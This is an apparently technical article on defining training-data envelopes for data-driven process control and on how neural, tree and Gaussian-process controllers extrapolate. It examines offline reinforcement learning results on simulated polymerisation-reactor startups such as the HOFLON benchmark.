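The simplest envelope limits each variable separately to the values in the record:

$$x_j^{\min}\le x_j\le x_j^{\max}\quad\text{for every variable } j$$

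In 10,000 rows the initiator would range from about 1.6 to 2.4 kg an hour and the jacket from about 334 to 342 K, so this test would accept the dangerous pair. *Obey validity limits of data-driven models* (Schweidtmann, Weber and colleagues, 2020) found that most earlier work used such ranges anyway. They suit simulations that sample every combination on a grid, but industrial records rarely cover all the combinations within the ranges.

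A range check catches a controller that moves a valve or a temperature far from its usual values, and anyone can do it by eye. Chan, Evripidou and colleagues (2026) report in *Uncertainty-Aware Hybrid Offline Reinforcement Learning with Online Action Selection* that the jacket temperature stayed between 340.1 and 344.4 K in all 100 of the simulated startups behind *HOFLON*, although it could have gone anywhere from 280 to 400 K. A range check would rule out over 96% of the jacket temperatures that the controller could choose.

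In regimes with little data, the observed range is too narrow. If a quantity such as initiator purity varies at random from one startup to the next, the chance that a new startup falls within the range of $n$ earlier ones is $1-2/(n+1)$. With three earlier startups, that chance is 50%, and the chance that five independent quantities of this kind all fall within their ranges is 3%.

The convex hull is the smallest region without dents that contains every recorded point. In two dimensions it is the shape of a rubber band stretched around the data:

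$$\Big\{\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lambda_i x_i \;:\; \lambda_i\ge 0,\ \sum_{i=1}^{N}\lambda_i=1\Big\}$$

Here the $x_i$ are the recorded rows and the $\lambda_i$ are weights. The hull excludes the dangerous pair (2, 2), which lies well to one side of the narrow sloping band of recorded pairs. The hull can also be written as linear constraints, which optimisers handle easily.

The convex hull's weakness is that it includes every point on the straight line between any two recorded points. Suppose the plant also makes a cooler grade, with 1.2 kg of initiator an hour and the jacket at 332 K, and operators always cool the jacket before they cut the initiator. The midpoint between the two grades, 1.6 kg an hour at 335 K, is inside the hull although the plant has never run near it. A single faulty reading can also greatly enlarge the hull. Schweidtmann and colleagues regard staying inside the hull as necessary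 but not sufficient for a valid prediction.

### The one-class support vector machine

A one-class support vector machine learns a boundary from examples of what is inside, with no examples of what is outside. Its usual form counts a point $x$ as inside if

$$\sum_{i}\alpha_i \exp\!\left(-\gamma\,\lVert x_i-x\rVert^2\right)-\rho\;\ge\;0$$

The sum runs over the support vectors, which are the recorded rows that training keeps. Each one contributes a bump of height $\alpha_i$ centred on that row, and a point is inside the envelope if the bumps there add up to at least $\rho$. The setting $\nu$ caps the share of training rows that can fall outside, so a few bad readings have little effect. The envelope can have curved edges, holes and separate regions.

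Choosing $\gamma$ is difficult. A large $\gamma$ makes the bumps narrow, so the envelope shrinks to small islands around the recorded rows, while a small $\gamma$ makes them wide, so they fill in holes and bends. (Schweidtmann and colleagues describe these effects the other way round, which conflicts with their formula.) Without examples from outside, an engineer has no direct way to tell which value is right.

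Schweidtmann and colleagues compared the two methods on eight invented data sets with two variables. For each set, they trained a small neural network to approximate a known function, then used an optimiser to find the point inside the hull or the support vector boundary where the network's output was lowest. They compared the network's prediction at that point with the true function's value.

| Shape of the data | Error with hull | Error with support vector machine |
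|---|---|---|
| Banana | 8.52 | 0.11 |
| Two circles | 3.65 | 0.01 |
| Box | 2.14 | 0.07 |
| Box with a hole | 1.65 | 0.70 |
| Circle with a hole | 0.41 | 0.02 |
| Two ovals | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Oval | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| Second box | 0.05 | 0.05 |

On the banana-shaped data set, the hull let the optimiser search the empty space inside the bend, where the network predicted −5.2 and the true value was about +3.3. The hull also did badly on the plain box, which has no bend or hole, because noisy points had stretched the hull's edges. The choice of method made almost no difference in three of the eight sets.

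They then looked at records from a sulphur recovery unit in Priolo, Italy, which turns a refinery's waste gases into sulphur. The network's inputs were five gas and air flows, each at four points in time, for a total of 20 numbers per row. Data with 20 dimensions can't be plotted directly, so they used persistent homology. This method draws a circle around every point, grows the circles, and records when clusters merge and when holes open and close. Holes that last over a wide range of circle sizes are probably real. The sulphur data had several such holes and a separate cluster, so a hull would have included regions where the plant had never operated.

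Schweidtmann and colleagues recommend the support vector machine if this analysis finds holes or clusters, and the hull otherwise. But the analysis cannot detect a bend. The banana-shaped data set has no holes or separate clusters, so their procedure would choose the hull for it, even though the hull did worst there. For the sulphur unit, they calculated a single move, in 0.33 seconds, and had no model of the plant to check whether it was good. Their evidence that the envelope improves decisions therefore comes from the invented shapes.

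### Distance to the nearest records

Another approach is to measure how far a new row is from its closest relatives in the record:

$$d_k(x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\lVert x-x_{(i)}\rVert$$

Here $x_{(1)},\dots,x_{(k)}$ are the $k$ nearest training rows, after dividing each variable by its standard deviation. Chan and colleagues use the ten nearest. In the two-variable example, an ordinary row near the average has ten neighbours within a few hundredths of a standard deviation, while the dangerous pair's ten nearest are all more than two standard deviations away. The method works for data of any shape, and it gives operators results they can check, such as "the closest match is from 12 March, during a grade change".

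With many variables, one abnormal reading has little effect on the total distance. If the variables are independent, the squared distance between two random rows averages 2 per variable. Moving one reading by four standard deviations adds 16. With two variables, the squared distance rises from 4 to 20, so the distance more than doubles. With 20 variables, it rises from 40 to 56, so the distance grows by only 18%. Process variables usually move together, which reduces this effect, but a separate range check on the critical ones is still worthwhile.

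The ten nearest rows may also be ten consecutive minutes of a single startup. The distance is then small even though the plant has been in that state only once. To avoid this, an engineer can take the nearest row from each of several startups.

Comparing each new row with millions of old ones takes time, so engineers often keep only a sample of the old rows. Christensen and colleagues, who use a related method, randomly kept 5,000 of their 622,110 aircraft states and got almost the same region as with all of them. A random sample of 5,000 rows from the hypothetical plant's record would have a 94% chance of missing all 30 depressuring rows, so the sample should include rows from every episode.

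### Principal-component statistics

Process engineers have long monitored plants with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the variables usually move together. It produces two numbers for each row:

$$T^2=\sum_{a=1}^{A}\frac{t_a^2}{\lambda_a},\qquad \mathrm{SPE}=\Big\lVert x-\sum_{a=1}^{A}t_a p_a\Big\rVert^2$$

Here $x$ is the standardised row, $p_a$ is one of the $A$ directions that the engineer keeps, $t_a$ is how far the row lies along it, and $\lambda_a$ is the variance of the data in that direction. $T^2$ measures how extreme the row is within the usual pattern, and the squared prediction error (SPE) measures how far it departs from that pattern.

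In the example, the main direction is "more initiator, colder jacket", with a variance of 1.95, and the remaining variance is 0.05. If the readings follow a normal distribution, 99% of rows have a $T^2$ below 6.6, and 99% have an SPE below 0.33.

| Initiator and jacket | $T^2$ | SPE | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 kg/h, 336 K | 4.1 | 0 | Inside |
| 2.2 kg/h, 340 K | 0 | 8 | Outside, because the pattern is broken |
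| 1.5 kg/h, 343 K | 25.6 | 0 | Outside, because the pattern holds but the row is extreme |

The dangerous pair has a $T^2$ of exactly zero, so an engineer who monitored only $T^2$ would think the row was average. With both numbers, the engineer can detect both unusual pairs and see what is unusual about each.

The method assumes that the data form a single, roughly elliptical cloud with linear relationships between variables. A plant with six grades has six clouds, and an ellipse around all of them includes the empty space between them. Fitting a separate model for each grade helps if each grade has enough data.

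### Gaussian-process variance

A Gaussian process is a model that gives each prediction together with an estimate of its own uncertainty. Schweidtmann, Bongartz and Mitsos (2022), in *Optimization with Trained Machine Learning Models Embedded*, give the variance as

$$\sigma^2(x)=K_{x,x}-K_{x,X}\,K_{X,X}^{-1}\,K_{X,x}$$

Here $X$ is the set of recorded inputs, and $K$ is the kernel, which measures how similar two inputs are. Close to the data, the second term nearly cancels the first, and far away it vanishes, leaving the full prior variance. In Chan and colleagues' reactor model, $\sigma$ had a median of 4.3 on startups held out of training and a ceiling of about 481 far from the data. Since $\sigma$ is in the same units as the predicted return, a controller can subtract a multiple of it from that prediction.

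The variance formula doesn't use the recorded outcomes, which affect the variance only indirectly, when training tunes the kernel. Apart from that effect, the variance would be just as low with a record that a faulty analyser had filled with nonsense as with good data. The variance also depends heavily on the kernel. If the record has one row and a new row is two standard deviations away, the common squared-exponential kernel gives a variance of 98% of its maximum with a length scale of 1, but 15% with a length scale of 5. Accuracy on held-out data may not show which kernel is better. Chan and colleagues tried two that were almost equally accurate on held-out startups but controlled the simulated reactor quite differently at most settings.

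*HOFLON* defines its envelope with an autoencoder, a network that compresses each row into a few numbers and then tries to reconstruct the row from them. The reconstruction error serves as the distance. Chan and colleagues note that neither this error nor the Gaussian-process variance necessarily grows steadily as a row moves away from the data.

### Later comparisons

*Constraint Learning to Define Trust Regions in Predictive-Model Embedded Optimization* (2022) uses synthetic data to compare several envelopes by how good an optimiser's decisions are when it is confined to each one. Isolation forests did best. These split the data at random until each point is alone, and treat points that need few splits as unusual. Nearest-neighbour distance and an elliptical boundary based on correlations did better than the convex hull and constraints based on principal components.

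In a more recent comparison, Christensen and colleagues used shapes with known boundaries and 1,000 training points each. They scored how well each method ranked points inside the shape above points outside it, with 1 as a perfect score.

| Method | Ring | Two blobs | Banana | Five-dimensional shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convex hull | 0.901 | 0.482 | 0.332 | 0.632 |
| One-class support vector machine | 0.817 | 0.997 | 0.337 | 0.868 |
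| Isolation forest | 0.918 | 0.972 | 0.821 | 0.675 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.991 | 0.984 | 0.970 | 0.854 |
| Mixture of bell curves | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.983 | 0.882 |
| Christensen and colleagues' kernel method | 0.990 | 0.985 | 0.970 | 0.856 |

The support vector machine was no better than the hull on this banana-shaped data set, the reverse of the 2020 result. The most likely reason is how its settings were chosen. Schweidtmann and colleagues adjusted $\gamma$ step by step for each shape, while Christensen and colleagues used an automatic rule to choose from a short list. An engineer fitting the method to plant data will also have to choose settings, but cannot plot the data to check whether those settings are suitable.

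The isolation forest did worse than nearest-neighbour distance on every shape, although it came first in the 2022 paper, which tested the quality of decisions. Christensen and colleagues' own method never came first, and they had no reason to understate its score because they were promoting it.

The hull did worst on the aircraft data. Christensen and colleagues removed the states in which two aircraft were within 300 feet of each other vertically and at most eight seconds from their closest approach. The hull of the remaining data included 55% of the test points from the removed region, compared with 4% for their method.

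None of these comparisons used plant records, which have many more variables and whose rows depend on earlier rows. Nearest-neighbour distance still looks like the best starting point because it did well on every shape and has few settings to get wrong.

### What the envelope has to include

The envelope needs to include every input the model uses. In *HOFLON*, the network that estimates future reward takes in the running integral of the control error, but the autoencoder does not. During the recorded startups, the basic loops hit their limits and froze their integrals. When the learned controller is running, the integrals keep growing, so early in a run the network receives values that were absent from its training data, and the autoencoder cannot detect them.

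A training envelope has to cover states and moves together, because an initiator feed of 2.0 kg an hour is routine at 350 K but dangerous in a cold reactor, where initiator builds up. *Mixed-Integer Optimization with Constraint Learning* (2021) uses a joint hull around decisions and their circumstances for the same reason, but allows a hull around the decisions alone when the data would be too sparse in the joint space. For a reactor, a hull around the feed rate alone would allow 2.0 kg an hour at any temperature, so a controller's designer should treat sparse data as a gap instead.

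An envelope computed only from current readings also misses how fast the plant is changing. Suppose the reactor is at 350 K now and was at 345 K ten minutes ago. Both temperatures appear in the record, but the hypothetical plant's startups took about seven hours to warm by 5 K. If each row includes earlier readings, as the inputs to the sulphur unit's network do, a fast rise becomes an unfamiliar combination that the methods above can detect. Adding the rate of change as a separate variable makes the rise stand out more.

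The length of the window depends on how long material stays in the reactor. This reactor holds 1,000 kg and receives about 180 kg an hour, so an average molecule spends 5.6 hours in it, and 41% of what goes in has not left five hours later, though some of it may have reacted. If a controller feeds initiator at 330 K for six hours, each ten-minute stretch may match some recorded startup that passed through 330 K quickly. Only a window of several hours, or a running total of initiator fed, would distinguish the two. A running total adds one variable, whereas six hours of one-minute readings would add 360.

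The equipment line-up needs different treatment because distances between on/off signals mean little. After standardising, stopping a pump that ran half the time moves a row by 2 standard deviations, while stopping one that was off 0.1% of the time moves it by 32. These distances reflect how often the pump stopped, not how much the reactor depends on it. It is simpler to look up the present line-up first, then measure distance only to rows recorded with the same line-up and the same equipment. If there are no such rows, the situation is off-support.

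### Setting the threshold

Distance is continuous, so the envelope needs a cutoff. Chan and colleagues hold some startups out of training, calculate the ten-neighbour distance for each row in those startups, and use the 99th percentile of these distances as the limit. Any new row beyond that limit is off-support.

By construction, about 1% of ordinary rows will also be beyond it. A plant that samples every minute has 1,440 rows a day, so this gives

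$$0.01\times 1440 = 14.4$$

false flags a day. At Chan and colleagues' half-hour interval it would be one every two days. If the plant has one genuine excursion of 30 minutes a month, about 430 false flags accompany 30 real ones, and only 6.5% of the flags mean anything. Neighbouring minutes resemble each other, so the 14 flags may come as one or two spells instead of 14 separate alarms.

Raising an alarm only after five flagged minutes in a row would filter out isolated flags, but a hydrocracker heating up by 50°C a minute would be 250°C hotter by then. Raising the limit to the 99.99th percentile would cut false flags to about one a week, but it would also widen the envelope, and estimating that percentile reliably takes far more held-out data.

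The held-out data should consist of whole runs, as in any test of the network. Random rows would be so close to their neighbours in the training set that the limit would be far too tight, and a new startup that runs 5 K from the old ones would be classed as off-support throughout.

Each regime also needs its own threshold. Startups and depressurings together make up 0.49% of the hypothetical plant's rows. A limit set to flag 1% of all rows could therefore flag every minute of every startup and still meet that target.

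Christensen and colleagues set the limit with split-conformal calibration, which guarantees a false-flag rate at or below $\varepsilon$ if there are at least $1/\varepsilon-1$ held-out examples that are interchangeable with future ones. For 1% that is 99 examples, and in their tests on invented shapes the actual rate was between 0.6% and 1.1%. Minutes from one startup are not interchangeable with minutes from the next, so each example has to be a whole startup. A plant that wants no more than 1% of normal startups to cross the limit at any point would need to hold out 99 startups. With only one held out, the lowest rate the method can guarantee is 50%.

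The guarantee covers only false flags. It doesn't limit how many unfamiliar rows the envelope wrongly includes, and it no longer holds when the plant drifts, for example as the jacket fouls. The choice of cut-off matters as much as the choice of method. On the five-dimensional shape, Christensen and colleagues' method ranked points fairly well, but with a fixed cut-off of 0.5 it included 86% of the points outside the shape.

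### Whether actions in the data are safe

Some papers on offline reinforcement learning treat the envelope as a safety limit. Durkin and colleagues describe their autoencoder as learning "what actions are safe" and expect the penalty based on it to stop the controller from taking unsafe actions.

Chan and colleagues' own benchmark is a weak test of this idea. They count a learned controller's startup as failed if its total reward is below 6,000, and by that standard 4 of the 100 startups in the training data also failed. Those four were poorly controlled but did not run away, and the highest temperature in any of the 100 was 360.3 K. Data like these contain hardly any dangerous actions to imitate. Even so, by the rule of three, 100 startups without a runaway are consistent with a runaway risk of up to 3% per startup.

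A training envelope drawn around the 1996 excursion at Tosco Avon would include waiting at 900°F without depressuring. Operators did not depressure as fast as the written rule required in any of the three documented excursions, so the correct action was outside the data, and a controller confined to the envelope could not have taken it.

An action's safety can also depend on what the historian doesn't record. Filling a vessel to a certain level may have been harmless only because of a trip that a technician has since bypassed. A controller that combines good moves from different startups may also produce a sequence that no crew has tried, even if each move is familiar.

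Christensen and colleagues state that their region includes unsafe conditions found in the record and excludes acceptable conditions missing from it. As a partial remedy, they label known bad states and shrink the region until it excludes them. On the aircraft data, this cut the share of dangerous test points that the region wrongly included from 4.2% to 0.55%. The remedy works only near labelled states.

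Hazard analysts could label the bad episodes, since they already study the incident reports. The network that predicts the plant's behavior should still train on the labelled rows, so two envelopes are needed, a wider one for deciding when to trust predictions and a narrower one for choosing control moves. Emergency actions such as depressuring should be exempt, so that a controller or operator can take them even though the historian data has no examples of them.

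## What a neural controller does outside its training data

A learned model returns a number for any input, and the controller acts on it, though nothing in the number shows whether the training data included similar inputs. The controller's behaviour outside the range of its training data depends on how the model extrapolates and on whether the controller copies past moves or searches for the best one.

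### How each kind of model extrapolates

Many neural networks use ReLU units, which output zero until a weighted sum of their inputs passes a threshold and then rise in a straight line. The output of a network of these units is made of straight pieces joined at kinks, and training puts the kinks where the data curve. Past the last kink, the output continues in a straight line. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) proves for two-layer networks that predictions quickly become linear along any straight path out from the origin. In its experiments, this happened almost as soon as the inputs left the training range.

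Older networks often use saturating units such as tanh, which level off for large inputs. *Periodic Extrapolative Generalisation in Neural Networks* (2022) notes that a network of these units tends to a constant. Each decision tree in a tree ensemble sorts a row into a box and outputs the number learned for that box. A row beyond the training data lands in an outermost box, so the prediction stays the same however far out the row is. Far from the training data, a Gaussian process returns to its prior mean, which engineers often set to the average of the training outputs, while its uncertainty rises to a ceiling.

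Suppose an engineer trains each model to predict the heat released in the polymerisation reactor, relative to the heat released at 350 K. The training data covers 340 to 360 K, and most of it is close to 350 K. The true values below follow from the activation energies that Durkin and colleagues use, with concentrations held fixed. The other rows of the table assume that each model fits perfectly up to 360 K.

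| Model | 360 K (edge of the data) | 375 K | 400 K |
|---|---|---|---|
| True heat release | 2.1 | 6.3 | 31 |
| ReLU network | 2.1 | 4.5 | 8.5 |
| Network with tanh units | 2.1 | Levelling off | A constant |
| Tree ensemble | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Gaussian process | 2.1 | Depends on the kernel | About 1.0 |

The ReLU network, the trees and the Gaussian process all predict far too little heat at 400 K, because the true curve bends upwards and their predictions do not. The Gaussian process has the largest error because it defaults to the heat release of ordinary production. A predictive controller using any of these models would underestimate a runaway. The ReLU network's linear extrapolation also falls to zero at about 328 K, so early in a cold startup, below that temperature, it would wrongly predict that the reaction absorbs heat.

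Errors within the range of the training data are much smaller. If the ReLU network has a kink every 5 K and is exact at each one, its largest error near 360 K is about 0.03. At 375 K the error is 1.7, about 50 times as large. Trained networks do somewhat worse than this ideal. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) fitted small ReLU networks to a simple curve in *Exactness at Inference*, and in 23 of 24 runs the errors were larger than those of the ideal straight pieces.

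Tree ensembles can be wrong by a large factor outside their training data. *Global tree forecasters collapse at the hierarchical aggregate* (2026) describes trees trained on individual series whose forecasts of the much larger total were 30 to 50 times too low. *Progression* (2024) found that forests that fit a straight line in each leaf did better than forests that predict a constant there, on every function it tested. *Uncertainty-Aware Extrapolation in Bayesian Oblique Trees* (2026) proposes putting a Gaussian process in each leaf, so that the uncertainty grows as an input moves away from the training data.

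A network's output can have a different shape from its individual units. Rocha and colleagues measured a network that used GELU, a smoothed version of ReLU, and found that it diverged in both directions, even though GELU itself flattens on one side and rises on the other. This is probably because a network contains units facing each way.

These rules describe inputs far beyond the data, but an input can also fall in a gap between two clusters of data, for example between two grades. The network interpolates between the clusters, but training does not determine the path it takes. The automation engineer McMillan, in *What are New Technologies and Approaches for Batch and Continuous Process Control?*, warns of "bizarre nonlinear predictions" outside the data and of places where the sign of a process gain reverses. A model with a reversed gain might predict that a colder jacket warms the reactor,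 and a controller using it would change the jacket temperature in the wrong direction. McMillan prefers methods based on principal components because they extrapolate linearly, which avoids absurd predictions but still underestimates a runaway reaction.

Linear extrapolation suits some imitation networks. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* reports that ReLU networks extend linear functions well. A proportional controller is linear (twice the error gives twice the correction), so a network that copies one may keep cooling the jacket sensibly at 362 K even if its data stopped at 360 K. It would not learn to shut off the initiator completely at some temperature, because that is a sudden jump in the response that the recorded moves don't include.

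### Why maximising a learned value picks out its errors

An imitation network makes whatever move its extrapolation gives. A controller that maximises a learned value compares many possible moves and takes the one with the highest estimate. If the estimates for some moves are too high, it tends to choose those moves.

In many forms of offline reinforcement learning the problem starts during training. The usual objective, as Durkin and colleagues write it, is the Bellman loss:

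$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\big)^2\Big]$$

The average covers the recorded rows, each of which gives a state $s$, an action $a$, a reward $r$ and the next state $s'$. The software sets the target for $Q(s,a)$ to the reward plus the discounted value of the best action available in $s'$. The historian records only one action in $s'$, but the software chooses the best from all possible actions, so the target depends on the network's value estimates for actions that nobody took.

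Suppose that 100 actions are equally good and that the network's errors on them are independent, with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest of the 100 estimates will be about 25 points too high on average. That error then enters the target for the state before. If the same excess $\delta$ arises at every step, the overestimate $B$ settles where

$$B=\gamma(B+\delta),\qquad\text{so}\qquad B=\frac{\gamma\,\delta}{1-\gamma}$$

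With a discount of 0.9 and an excess of 25 points, the overestimate is 225 points.

A controller that learns by trial would eventually try the overrated action, receive a poor reward and lower its estimate. A controller trained offline, only on recorded data, gets no new data to correct the estimate. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) lists distribution shift, the mismatch between the learned policy's choices and the recorded ones, as a key challenge of offline reinforcement learning. Durkin and colleagues add that the usual ways of stabilising training, such as using a second copy of the network to calculate the targets, reduce the overestimate only slightly.

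Model predictive control has the same weakness. Its optimiser searches for moves with good predicted outcomes, and a wrong prediction can look better than any correct one. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Rotation Profile Control in Tokamaks* (Sonker, Farre Kaga and colleagues, 2026) calls this model exploitation, in which a policy does well in the learned model but fails on the real system.

Implicit Q-learning avoids the problem in training by never evaluating unrecorded actions. If half the recorded actions in some state led to a value of 0 and half to a value of 10, the ordinary average is 5. Implicit Q-learning penalises underestimates more heavily than overestimates, and if the ratio is nine to one, the best estimate becomes 9. This estimate approaches the best recorded outcome but cannot exceed it. The method then trains a policy to copy the recorded actions, with more weight on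 those that did better than the estimate.

*HOFLON* fits its value function to logged rewards, so training doesn't maximise over actions and errors don't compound. However, the optimiser still maximises the estimated value when it chooses each move on the plant. That estimate also assumes that the old control practice resumes after one action, but the learned controller chooses the next action too.

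### HOFLON on a reactor and a paper machine

Durkin and colleagues use an ensemble of 1,600 decision trees for the value function. Small neural networks fitted the data too poorly, and a Gaussian process trained on 500 of the rows controlled the plant badly. At each step, the controller searches for the best action using three methods, which together take about a quarter of a second.

Each controller ran the reactor startup 100 times in the simulator that had produced the training data, with the same range of starting conditions and the same noise.

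| Controller | Mean total reward | Standard deviation | Typical polymer error (scaled) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical loops with random tuning | 10,135 | 1,561 | 0.222 |
| Implicit Q-learning | 10,583 | 86 | 0.242 |
| HOFLON | 13,044 | 139 | 0.187 |

HOFLON's average reward was higher than the best logged startup's. Chan and colleagues later reported a reward of 12,327 for that startup, which would make HOFLON's average about 6% higher. This comparison is approximate because the two papers' averages for the historical runs differ by about 3%. Implicit Q-learning was much more consistent than the historical loops but scored only 4% higher.

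The second task was a grade change on a simulated paper machine. The controller had to raise the paper's weight from 64 to 102 grams per square metre and its ash content from 7% to 17%, while keeping the moisture at 9%. It adjusted the flows of pulp stock and clay filler, the steam pressure and the machine speed. HOFLON again scored higher than implicit Q-learning and, on average, higher than the best recorded run. It held ash and moisture closer to target than either, but was slightly worse on paper weight. Durkin and colleagues attribute this to the weights in the objective, which they did not tune separately for each variable.

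Both tasks are simulated, and the paper-machine model is linear, so it cannot reproduce the sudden changes in behaviour that make extrapolation dangerous in the reactor.

### Startups with and without a penalty

Chan and colleagues examined what keeps HOFLON close to its data, using the same reactor benchmark and its 100 logged startups. They trained five versions of each value function and tested each version on three sequences of measurement noise, giving 15 runs per controller. They counted a total reward below 6,000 as a failure.

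Without HOFLON's autoencoder penalty, which lowers the score of actions unlike those in the recorded data, four of the 15 runs failed. In those runs, the polymer concentration overshot its target of 100 kg per cubic metre, averaging between 114 and 163 late in the run, and the reactor temperature peaked at 367 to 375 K. With the penalty at its published weight, no run failed.

At one startup state, the penalty varied by only 0.024 points across all possible actions, while the predicted value varied by 247. Such a small penalty can still decide between neighbouring actions, because a tree ensemble's predictions change in steps and many neighbouring actions have exactly the same predicted value. HOFLON's protection therefore depends partly on how trees extrapolate, and another kind of model might not get the same protection.

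Chan and colleagues then replaced the trees and the autoencoder with a single Gaussian process. It gives a predicted return $\mu$ and an uncertainty $\sigma$ for each action, and the controller takes the action with the highest value of

$$\mu(s,a)-\kappa\,\sigma(s,a)$$

after a small deduction for large moves. The multiplier $\kappa$ sets how heavily uncertainty counts.

With $\kappa$ at zero, 13 of the 15 runs failed. After a median of 10 hours the controller set the coolant to 400 K, the highest value allowed, and the reactor ran away to between 553 and 568 K. The other two runs did not fail but still peaked at 374 to 375 K. At 400 K the Gaussian process had no data nearby, so it predicted its prior mean, the average return in the log. An action like this scores higher than the familiar actions whenever their predicted returns are below average, even though the model has no information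 about it.

The deduction for large moves was too small to prevent this. It was about 0.001 points for moving the coolant from 342 K to 400 K, while predicted returns differ by hundreds. A jacket at 342 K removes about 4 kW from a reactor at 350 K, while one at 400 K adds 25 kW. With the benchmark's heat capacity, that would warm the reactor by about 17 K in one half-hour control interval, even without extra heat of reaction. In their paper on action correction, Durkin and colleagues put the onset of runaway in this kind of reactor at about 365 K, so one such move could trigger it.

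With $\kappa = 3$, none of the 15 runs failed. The median return was 13,464 and the lowest was 13,398, compared with 13,393 and 12,411 for HOFLON. The reactor temperature never exceeded 355.7 K. At the startup state that Chan and colleagues examined, the penalty was about 32 points near the recorded actions and up to 1,411 points far from them.

A simple range check on the coolant temperature, with no model of uncertainty, would have flagged the move to 400 K, which was 56 K above the highest value in the log, 344.4 K. Even the declared equipment limits might have been enough. One table in *HOFLON* gives the coolant a maximum of 355 K, although the controller's scaling lets it reach 400 K. A coolant check may not have caught the tree-based controller's four failures, in which the polymer overshot, because overshoot depends heavily on the initiator feed.

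The penalty's strength also depends on the kernel. With a smoother kernel and $\kappa$ at zero, all 15 runs failed, but in a different way. The controller drifted into states where every action had nearly the same predicted return and uncertainty. The polymer concentration then settled near 84 kg per cubic metre, and the highest reactor temperature was 359.6 K. When Chan and colleagues added HOFLON's autoencoder penalty, which had protected another controller, to this one, all 15 runs ended in runaway, with peaks between 386 and 553 K. The reactor was already outside the training data, where reconstruction error is a poor guide, but that error was the only term that still distinguished one action from another.

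### The integrator that kept running

The running integral of the control error, which HOFLON's autoencoder does not check, can leave the range of the training data while every plant reading is normal. A tree ensemble's prediction stops changing once the integral passes the outermost split, so the controller can still work. A Gaussian process instead returns its prior when the integral is far from the training data, even if the temperature, concentrations and action are all ordinary. Chan and colleagues therefore removed the integrals from the Gaussian process's inputs.

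A drawback of this fix is that without an integral the reactor can settle slightly off target. The offset was 0.20 K with $\kappa$ at 3 and 2.0 K with the smoother kernel. In the second case, the controller fed 1.32 kg of initiator an hour, compared with 1.77 kg in the logged loops. A steady 2 K error might be unacceptable for product quality, although the run counts as a success by its total reward.

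The fault arose because part of the new controller behaved differently from the matching part of the controller that produced the data. Engineers can look for such differences before installation by comparing how the old and new controllers calculate every input, including filters, frozen integrals and values held over from the last sample.

### Leaving the envelope without failing

Chan and colleagues also counted the off-support steps in the first 20 hours of each run, judging each step by its distance to the nearest logged rows.

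| Controller | Failed runs | Median share of early steps off-support | Highest reactor temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trees, no penalty | 4 of 15 | 45% | 374.7 K |
| Trees with HOFLON's penalty | 0 of 15 | 35% | 363.6 K |
| Trees, penalty 10,000 times as large | 0 of 15 | 22% | 356.8 K |
| Gaussian process, $\kappa=0$ | 13 of 15 | 80% | 567.7 K |
| Gaussian process, $\kappa=3$ | 0 of 15 | 7.5% | 355.7 K |
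| Smoother Gaussian process, $\kappa=3$ | 0 of 15 | 48% | 355.8 K |

HOFLON completed every startup with 14 of its first 40 steps (35%) off-support. The smoother Gaussian process took 48% of its early steps off-support and had no failures, while the trees without a penalty took 45% off-support and failed four times. The share of off-support steps therefore cannot separate good runs from bad ones. With the first kernel and $\kappa$ at 0.5, the share was 42%, again with no failures, and median returns differed by less than 1% across all values of $\kappa$ from 0.5 to 3.

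A controller that reaches the target faster than any logged startup has to pass through combinations of readings and moves that appear in none of the logs. A rule that disengaged the controller at its first step outside the training data would probably have stopped most of HOFLON's successful runs.

A run that succeeds outside the envelope may still have come close to an accident. HOFLON's hottest run reached 363.6 K, compared with 360.3 K for the hottest of the 100 logged startups, and was within 2 K of the approximate onset of runaway. The total reward barely reflects this. An engineer judging such a controller would need to check the peak temperature as well as the reward, and consider what a slightly more active batch of initiator would have done.

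Chan and colleagues acknowledge the limits of their experiments, which used one simulator and one starting state and varied only the measurement noise between runs. The results therefore don't cover a fouled jacket or a failing pump. They also chose $\kappa=3$ using the same three noise sequences on which they report the results, whereas a fair test would use new ones. Even if the 15 runs were independent, observing no failures would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 18% at 95% confidence. The runs are not independent, because some share a value function or a noise sequence.

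Setting $\kappa=3$ also gives a weaker statistical guarantee than it appears to. If the uncertainty is accurate, the true return from any single action exceeds $\mu-3\sigma$ with 99.87% probability. However, the optimiser examines several hundred actions and picks the one with the highest result, which favours actions whose return is overestimated. If the errors on 300 actions were independent, there would be a one in three chance that at least one action's true return fell below its bound. Errors on neighbouring actions are similar, so the real chance is smaller, but nobody has calculated it for this controller.

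### Correcting an action before it reaches the plant

A penalty changes how the controller chooses an action. Durkin and colleagues tried changing the action afterwards. A second network predicts the cost of each action, which they define as the polymer error plus the temperature error. Just before the controller sends an action to the reactor, the software shifts it a small step in the direction that lowers the predicted cost:

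$$a_{\text{new}}=a-\eta\,\nabla_a\,\hat c(s,a)$$

Here $\hat c$ is the predicted cost and $\eta$ the step size. An ordinary network can have many dips in its cost surface, and following the slope may lead into a false one. Durkin and colleagues therefore use an input convex network, whose cost surface over the actions is bowl-shaped for any state. They get this shape by allowing only non-negative weights and upward-curving units on the path from action to cost.

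The tests covered the startup and two grade changes, one from 350 to 355 K with less polymer and one in the opposite direction. For each task, a score of 0 is the worst logged run and 100 is the best.

| Controller | Startup | To the hotter grade | To the cooler grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logged runs, average | 39.4 | 52.6 | 41.4 |
| Imitation | 41.2 | 72.6 | 4.7 |
| Imitation with correction | 66.2 | 80.8 | 66.9 |
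| Implicit Q-learning | 98.6 | 89.0 | 88.4 |
| Implicit Q-learning with correction | 96.7 | 90.4 | 88.9 |

The correction helped the imitation network a great deal, especially on the change to the cooler grade, where the network had copied the sluggish moves common in the log. It made little difference to implicit Q-learning on average and slightly lowered its startup score, although the worst startup improved from 72.7 to 81.1.

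The convex network controlled the reactor better than an ordinary one, even though it predicted cost less accurately, with an average error of 2.20 against 0.47. The two networks often differed on whether the coolant should be warmer or colder. This can happen because the logged loops made similar moves in similar states. An ordinary network can then predict the cost accurately from the state alone and learn little about the effect of the action. The correction uses the slope of the cost with respect to the action, which accuracy on held-out rows doesn't measure.

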